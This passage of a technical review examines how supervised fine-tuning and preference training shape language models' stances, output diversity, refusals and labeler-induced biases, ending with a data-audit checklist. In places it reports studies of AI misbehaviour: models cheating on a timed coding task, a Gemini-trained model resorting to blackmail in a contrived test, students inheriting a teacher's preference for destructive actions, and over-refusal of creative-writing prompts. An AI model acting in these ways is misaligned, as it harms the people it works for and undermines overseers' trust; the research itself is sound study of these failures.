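| Climate change action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes, but not the change of 0.27, which is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine combinations of topic and method, which looks more like a consistent push away from neutrality than random drift. Stances on abortion remained fairly stable, though, when the researchers used HH-RLHF, the human comparisons also known as Anthropic-HH.

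Their explanation for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in tone or length. This fits Ryan and colleagues' inference that preference training leaves opinions alone on subjects its prompts never raise. To test it, Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons in which the stances did differ. For 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer always won, and in the other the opposing answer did. Starting from Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, the winning stance changed by these amounts:

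| Topic | Winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can replace a stance learned in SFT if the comparisons are about that stance. The paper says DPO moves a model only partway when the winning stance conflicts with what SFT taught. That fits the immigration results reasonably well, but on abortion DPO raised opposition by 0.90, more than it raised support in the opposite condition.

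The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty. When they varied the coefficient $\beta$, large values kept the model close to its SFT stance and smaller ones allowed more movement. This expected result supports the idea that the penalty preserves what SFT taught. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has no reference policy and also barely increased opposition on these topics. Learning rate may account for some of the difference between methods, since PPO and SimPO used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and DPO used a rate 20 times higher.

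According to the paper, a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to the SFT model, but DPO's own formula implies the opposite. The formula defines an answer's implied reward as $\beta$ times its log ratio to the reference policy. If raters prefer one of two answers by 3 to 1, the rewards must differ by $\ln 3 = 1.10$, so the log ratios must differ by $1.10/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.2 at $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows more movement away from the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ can push the model harder early in training, so a run that stops early might show the reverse. Developers should use the formula to choose a starting value, then check the result on their own model.

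The results for models trained on Alpaca need correcting before anyone relies on them. The paper reports identical changes in stance for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B, to two decimal places on every topic, so at least one set must be wrong. If the numbers belong to one of the models, PPO doesn't always change stances so little, since they include a rise of 0.54 in opposition to progressive economic and social policies.

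### SFT-only and production Gemini

In an informal 2026 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison with much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages of training.

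The team tested the models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sounded harmful. In a coding test, the models had to speed up an algorithm that a script timed, and an automated rater counted how often they cheated. The team also ran automated raters on answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected.

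This is valuable evidence because outside researchers rarely get to compare a production model with its own SFT version. But the team warns that the finding may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini, and that many of the automated raters' positive results on user prompts are probably false. The team credits the combination of pretraining and SFT, so the comparison can't show what SFT changed in the base model. Two models with similar rates can also make different decisions, for example if each cheats 10% of the time but on different problems.

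The post also doesn't show how much labelers contributed. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the SFT answers, the new models could have learned behavior from them that originally came from reinforcement learning. The tests also concern safety, so reinforcement learning could still have changed the length, tone or variety of the production models' answers.

### Diversity by training stage

The most detailed measurements of variety come from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks. Their main measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering,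 the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Models | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

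For the Think models, SFT caused almost all of the loss and later training undid none of it, so $U$ is zero. For the Instruct models, $U$ is about −0.74 because the later stages caused a further loss of 28 points.

Instruct SFT began from the Think SFT model, so the Instruct row doesn't show the effect of a single round of SFT on a base model. Instruct SFT made the answers more varied, raising the share of the base model's diversity that remained from 38% to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the likely reason is that the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources than the Think data, which two teacher models had written. They didn't vary the number of sources separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

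People wrote little of this data, so labelers' tastes can't explain the pattern directly. But a small team of labelers could produce the same pattern. If two labelers wrote all the demonstrations, a model might learn two ways of answering where the base model had many.

A drop in variety does no harm when it comes from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained among correct answers, so SFT and later training had mostly removed mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so the correct answers themselves had become more alike.

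Different measures can give opposite results. In creative writing, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model chose the final model's stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A developer who used only the judge and the wording score would have missed that the stories were becoming more alike in meaning.

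Narrowing also makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the method lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

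### When later training changes more

Some other studies found that the largest loss of diversity came after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues report that Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, and that O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage. But Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. In the Olmo results, reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of the Instruct model's answers to GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, far more than its average effect across tasks.

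*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared three mathematics models: a Qwen base model, a DeepSeek model made from it by SFT, and a Skywork model made from the DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and it chose more varied tokens. Reinforcement learning then made single attempts more reliable but reduced the variety of answers. A different organization trained each model, so differences in their data could explain part of these changes.

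This narrowing can spread from one question to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made answers less varied even on questions the model hadn't yet solved. The model had produced no correct answers to reinforce on those questions, so the loss of variety must have carried over from the ones it had solved. This kind of training rewards correct answers rather than answers that raters prefer, so a developer can't assume that every loss of variety comes from raters.

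Later training can also restore abilities that SFT weakened. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model reached 17.5% accuracy on the changed game early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and returned to 15.4% after reinforcement learning, recovering three quarters of the loss. When SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the lost ability. The paper is only modest evidence because its accuracies are low and it is a rough draft that still contains the researchers' notes to themselves.

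That kind of repair also depends on the reward. Rewarding correct equations encourages a model to relearn arithmetic but doesn't discourage a confident tone or an overused phrase. The damage isn't inevitable, though. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can generalize better than reinforcement learning if its data is well mixed and it uses as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning does. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered more when it started from a stronger SFT checkpoint. Developers should therefore test several checkpoints on changed tasks before later training rather than count on it to repair a bad one.

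## Correcting the bias in the data

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a bias, but removing it usually requires changing the data and training again. The cheapest corrections use information that developers often collect and then throw away, while the most expensive need experts to read the answers.

### Keeping records

Rejected answers are the most useful data to keep. In the example of raters who like long answers, 52% of the accepted answers are long. A developer who has only the accepted answers can't tell whether the raters favored length or about half the drafts were already long. With the rejected answers too, the developer can calculate the acceptance rate for each length by counting.

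Each record should also include a pseudonym for the labeler, the raw rating, the version of the instructions, and the model and settings used to generate any draft. If hedged answers become much more common the week after a guideline changes, the change is the likely cause. Labeler pseudonyms let the developer test the model on examples from writers left out of training, or estimate which labelers are reliable. *REALM* (2026) estimates the probability that each labeler gives the true label, whereas standard SFT treats all labels as equally reliable. The method needs a fixed set of possible labels, so it doesn't apply directly to written answers. It is also trained without the true labels, so it could rate labelers who share a mistake as reliable.

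*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes annotation platforms that log work automatically and keep old versions. Few developers publish such records. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped describing their labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022. They give HelpSteer2 as a better example, a public set of rated answers that at first included only the average of five people's scores and was later updated to include the individual scores.

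Records don't remove bias by themselves. They also miss whatever happens outside the platform, such as a ruling made in a chat room or an answer pasted from a chatbot.

### Reweighting accepted answers

With acceptance rates for each kind of answer, a developer can cancel the raters' preference for length by giving some answers less weight in the SFT loss. The weight for a long answer is the acceptance rate of short answers divided by that of long ones, among answers that are equally correct. For correct long answers this is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and for wrong long answers 0.1/0.4 = 0.25:

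| Kind of answer | Share of accepted answers | Weight | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 36% | 1 | 52.5% |
| Correct and long | 31% | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Wrong and short | 12% | 1 | 17.5% |
| Wrong and long | 21% | 0.25 | 7.5% |

The correction returns long answers to 30% of the total, as in the base model, and raises the share of correct answers from 67% to 75%. Correctness improves because the raters were especially lenient with wrong long answers. The distribution is now 0.13 nats from the base model instead of 0.18, and all of that distance comes from the change in correctness. A model that learned the weighted data perfectly would reproduce the last column.

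These weights depend on correctness labels from someone other than the original raters. If the checker also assumes every long answer is correct, all long answers get a weight of 0.5, and the result is 35% long and 70% correct. Independent labels are scarce. Software can check arithmetic and some code, but a knowledgeable person has to check most advice.

A developer with a reliable label for every answer could do better by deleting the wrong answers and halving the weight of the correct long ones. Every answer would then be correct, and 30% would be long. Without labels, the developer can give every long answer a weight of 0.4, which also brings the share of long answers back to 30% and raises correctness to 70.5%. This gives about two fifths of the improvement possible with labels. It assumes that the base model's answers were the right length, which users may dispute.

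Weights can also lose their effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence a neural network early in training but matter less with each epoch, provided the network can separate the training examples perfectly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), regularization, which discourages extreme parameter values, partly restores the effect, but how much depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

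An SFT model trained for one or two epochs probably doesn't fit its data closely enough for this to matter much, but one trained for sixteen might. Keeping a random half or quarter of the long answers is safer than weighting them. The expected shares are the same, and the dropped answers can't regain their influence because the model never sees them.

More elaborate weighting isn't necessarily better. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that several ways of selecting 5% of the fine-tuning data beat training on all of it, but a competing method that recalculated its weights after every selection was markedly unstable. The paper selected data to suit a target task, so it doesn't test whether weights remove a rater's bias.

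### Dropping answers and swapping them

An answer's length is easy to see. When a trait is harder to spot, developers often try to find and delete the answers that show it. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why such filtering often works badly. The team had already found that SFT-only Gemini models behave much like production ones.

The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set. Another was Olmo's original set, written by two other reasoning models. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 supplied two more. The researchers measured three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test, and expressing negative emotion after a user repeatedly says the model is wrong.

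The model trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date and engaged in blackmail. The one trained on Olmo's answers largely did neither, and the results for Kimi and GLM also tended to follow the teacher. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers changed the prompts, whichever teacher had written the answers.

They then looked for the prompts responsible. Either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date on 734 of the prompts, and one or the other involved role-play on 540. For doubts about the date, the researchers changed only the 734 date-related prompts, and for blackmail only the 540 role-play prompts. The pattern was the same:

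| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Dropped | Gemini | Still present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Mostly gone |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo | Mostly absent |

Dropping 5% to 7% of the prompts had little effect, but swapping their answers had a large one. One explanation is that the remaining answers contain milder versions of the trait that the filter misses. Another is that the model generalizes from the remaining answers to the sort of assistant that would write them, which also doubts the date. In either case, the remaining answers still teach the trait after filtering. Swapping works better because it gives the model examples of different behavior on the prompts where the trait is strongest.

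The results count against two other explanations. Pretraining alone can't have determined the date and blackmail traits, since training on different answers removed them. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits even from unrelated data, is thought to require both models to start from the same parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash didn't. The experiments don't show whether mild traces or an inferred assistant explains the traits. The blackmail result is harder to interpret because almost every swap affected how much the model blackmailed. Using Gemini's answers on 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

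Models wrote all of these answers, so applying the result to human labelers is an inference. A single labeler's habit appears only in that person's answers, and deleting them might well remove it. A taste that all the labelers share is more like the trait of a single teacher model, since it appears throughout the dataset. A developer could test this by retraining once without the suspect answers and once with replacements from a differently recruited team.

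Other experiments suggest that filters miss a lot. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on examples from a teacher that preferred destructive actions. The examples had already been filtered by keyword, and a language model checking for meaning removed only one more out of 1,200. The students' average rate of destructive behavior was 35.5% before that example was removed and 41.8% after. The increase means little, because removing that one example moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%.

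*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted unwanted traits in training data and compared several remedies. For broad, diffuse traits, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than the other remedies, including inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompt to make the model less likely to show it unprompted. Overconfidence and wordiness are also broad traits, so token filtering may be less reliable for them too.

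Swapping in answers that the student model didn't write can lower its accuracy on other tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's rewrites of a set of training answers with the student's own rewrites. GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended trait more strongly, but the student's versions preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a larger model, mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trait. Another model's answers to the same prompts didn't help. Human replacements are also unlike the student's own writing, so they may lower accuracy too, though the paper didn't test them.

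Matched pairs of examples can help when the bias is a habit of agreeing with users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes training data that presents a false statement and a true one in otherwise identical wording, then corrects the false one and confirms the true one. A model can't fit both examples by always agreeing or always objecting. The method has several other components, so its results can't show how much the pairs contribute.

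### When labelers don't know

A labeler who can't answer a prompt may bluff if the form requires an answer. A "can't answer" option removes this pressure and is easy to add. The developer can then pass the prompt to another labeler. Given Schulman's argument about mismatched knowledge, the developer should check what the base model knows before using a refusal as the demonstration.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of matching on 3,468 examples from OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers and other crowdworkers. A helper model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. The helper then removed the unknown claims,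 or wrote a refusal if too little was left.

Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies after training on the original answers, and 56.2% after training on the rewritten ones. But the model also declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from four, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. On a broader set of subjects, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals out of 500.

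A more controlled test kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and changed only the share of known claims in the other answers:

| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet only the model whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. Adding "I don't know" examples therefore seems to do little if the rest of the data still trains the model to claim things it doesn't know. Removing half of the unknown claims may not be enough either. The number of claims per answer varied somewhat between the sets, and the test covered only one base model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

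This correction can go too far. On a test of instruction-following, the model trained on rewritten answers refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing. The correction can also miss some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse prompts that would otherwise lead to errors unconnected to anything they had stored about the subject. A Llama model learned to refuse 82% of new prompts of this kind, but only 28% of those where the error came from associations with the subject. Training directly on the second kind raised that figure to only 33%.

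Later training can change refusals in either direction. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, models almost never refused unanswerable questions. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable raised one model's refusal rate on unanswerable math problems from 1% to 81%. Becker and colleagues found that Olmo 3's refusals to write a biography rose from nine after SFT to 229 after later training.

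### Several raters per answer

Adding raters reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers implies that one labeler picks the answer most labelers favor about 84% of the time. A majority vote among three independent labelers would pick it 93% of the time.

Majority voting strengthens shared tastes in the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good and each rater has a 62% chance of choosing the longer one. Three raters voting together will choose it 68% of the time, and nine will choose it 77% of the time. If the developer keeps every rating, the longer answer receives 62% of the choices on average, however many raters there are.

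Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared ways of combining ratings by retraining seven models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per answer. They used DPO, so the results concern preference training rather than SFT. A more negative number means a larger reduction in toxicity:

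| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The paper stresses that keeping every rating beat majority voting by 53%. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, so the study gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Averaging also beat using one rater, and this comparison is the clearest because both methods cover the same answers. Using only unanimous answers may have done poorly because there were only about 260 of them; raters disagreed on the other 85%. A language model scored toxicity, and the study didn't measure whether minority views survived.

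The best evidence for SFT comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained base models for one epoch on data from more than 40 sources, including many people's answers to the same questions. They then compared the models' answer probabilities with those of real groups on new datasets, using a divergence score where zero is a perfect match. On an international opinion survey, the divergence for Gemma 3 12B was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 0.077 for their version. Across 21 comparisons, their models beat the base model in ten, tied in ten and lost in one.

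SFT can therefore preserve disagreement if the data contains it. However, these models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard benchmarks and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Matching the spread of labelers' answers is also the wrong goal for questions of fact. If 30% of labelers think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that matches them will output that claim 30% of the time.

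A developer therefore has to separate legitimate disagreement from mistakes. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish individual ratings. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. The study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses labelers' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping differences between groups. Models trained on the resulting data did significantly better than models trained on data combined in traditional ways.

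Recruiting labelers from different groups addresses bias from tastes that one group of labelers shares but users don't. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness differed by 0.049 between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and by 0.046 between models trained on white and Black people's ratings. These effects are smaller than the difference between combining ratings by averaging and by majority vote.

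Reweighting the answers of an unrepresentative team of labelers is cheaper than hiring a new team, but riskier. Suppose a group makes up half of the users but only two of 40 labelers. Those two labelers' answers would need a weight of 10, and everyone else's about 0.53. Half of the training signal would then come from two people and reflect their personal quirks.

### Expert checks

Adding raters doesn't fix an error that all of them miss, but experts can fix it. Experts should probably spend their time checking facts rather than polishing the writing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) added wrong labels, grammatical errors and typos to training data. Wrong labels did the most harm, according to the summary of that study in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026).

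Retraining experiments support correcting labels, though mostly on narrow tasks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected only the training labels for a task in which a model identifies a word's intended meaning. Three systems that had been stuck at around 79% to 83% accuracy for a decade improved by several points on tests that kept their original labels. A language model made the corrections, so the result shows the value of better labels, but not of human experts in particular.

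Few language tasks have a clear measure of success, but in robotics, developers can sometimes use one instead of relying on human judgment. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) used the outcomes of a robot's own attempts to decide which human demonstrations to remove. Retraining on the rest raised average success rates by 15% to 35%. Filtering worked, perhaps because the flaws were in particular demonstrations rather than in a preference shared by all of them.

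The price of expert review depends on how much of the data is reviewed. Over 50 employed annotators worked on *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), and experienced colleagues with PhDs reviewed all their work. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), ten clinical and biomedical experts reviewed a 10% sample of model-generated items at about $2 per item, and 94.8% of the sampled items passed the final audit. At those rates, reviewing 1,000 items from a 10,000-item dataset would cost about $2,000 and find about 52 bad ones, leaving roughly 470 among the 9,000 unreviewed items.

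*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes sending experts the items on which several language models disagree. This saves money but misses mistakes that the models share, so some of the budget should go to expert review of a random sample. The experts' taste in style can still enter the data with either approach, but asking them to mark false claims without rewriting the answers limits this.

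### An audit checklist

A developer can run these checks in order and stop to fix the data after any failure:

| Step | What to do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Trace 50 random training answers back to their labeler, instructions and rejected alternatives | Any answer can't be traced |
| Selection | Have independent checkers grade accepted and rejected drafts, then compare acceptance rates for equally correct answers | Long or confident answers pass more often, by more than chance |
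| Reweighting | Retrain with the weights and compare length and accuracy on new prompts | The excess length remains, or accuracy falls |
| Filtering | Retrain once with suspect answers dropped and once with them swapped | Dropping leaves the trait unchanged, or swapping lowers scores on unrelated tests |
| Missing knowledge | Test questions the base model answers reliably and questions it never gets right | The model still guesses on the latter, or refuses many of the former |
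| Disagreement | Compare the model's answers with labelers' answers to new questions of taste | Labelers split 60 to 40, but the model gives one answer almost every time |
| Facts | Have experts grade a random sample without seeing the ratings | Top-rated answers are no more accurate than the ones just below them |
| Later training | Repeat the tests after preference optimization | A corrected bias has returned |
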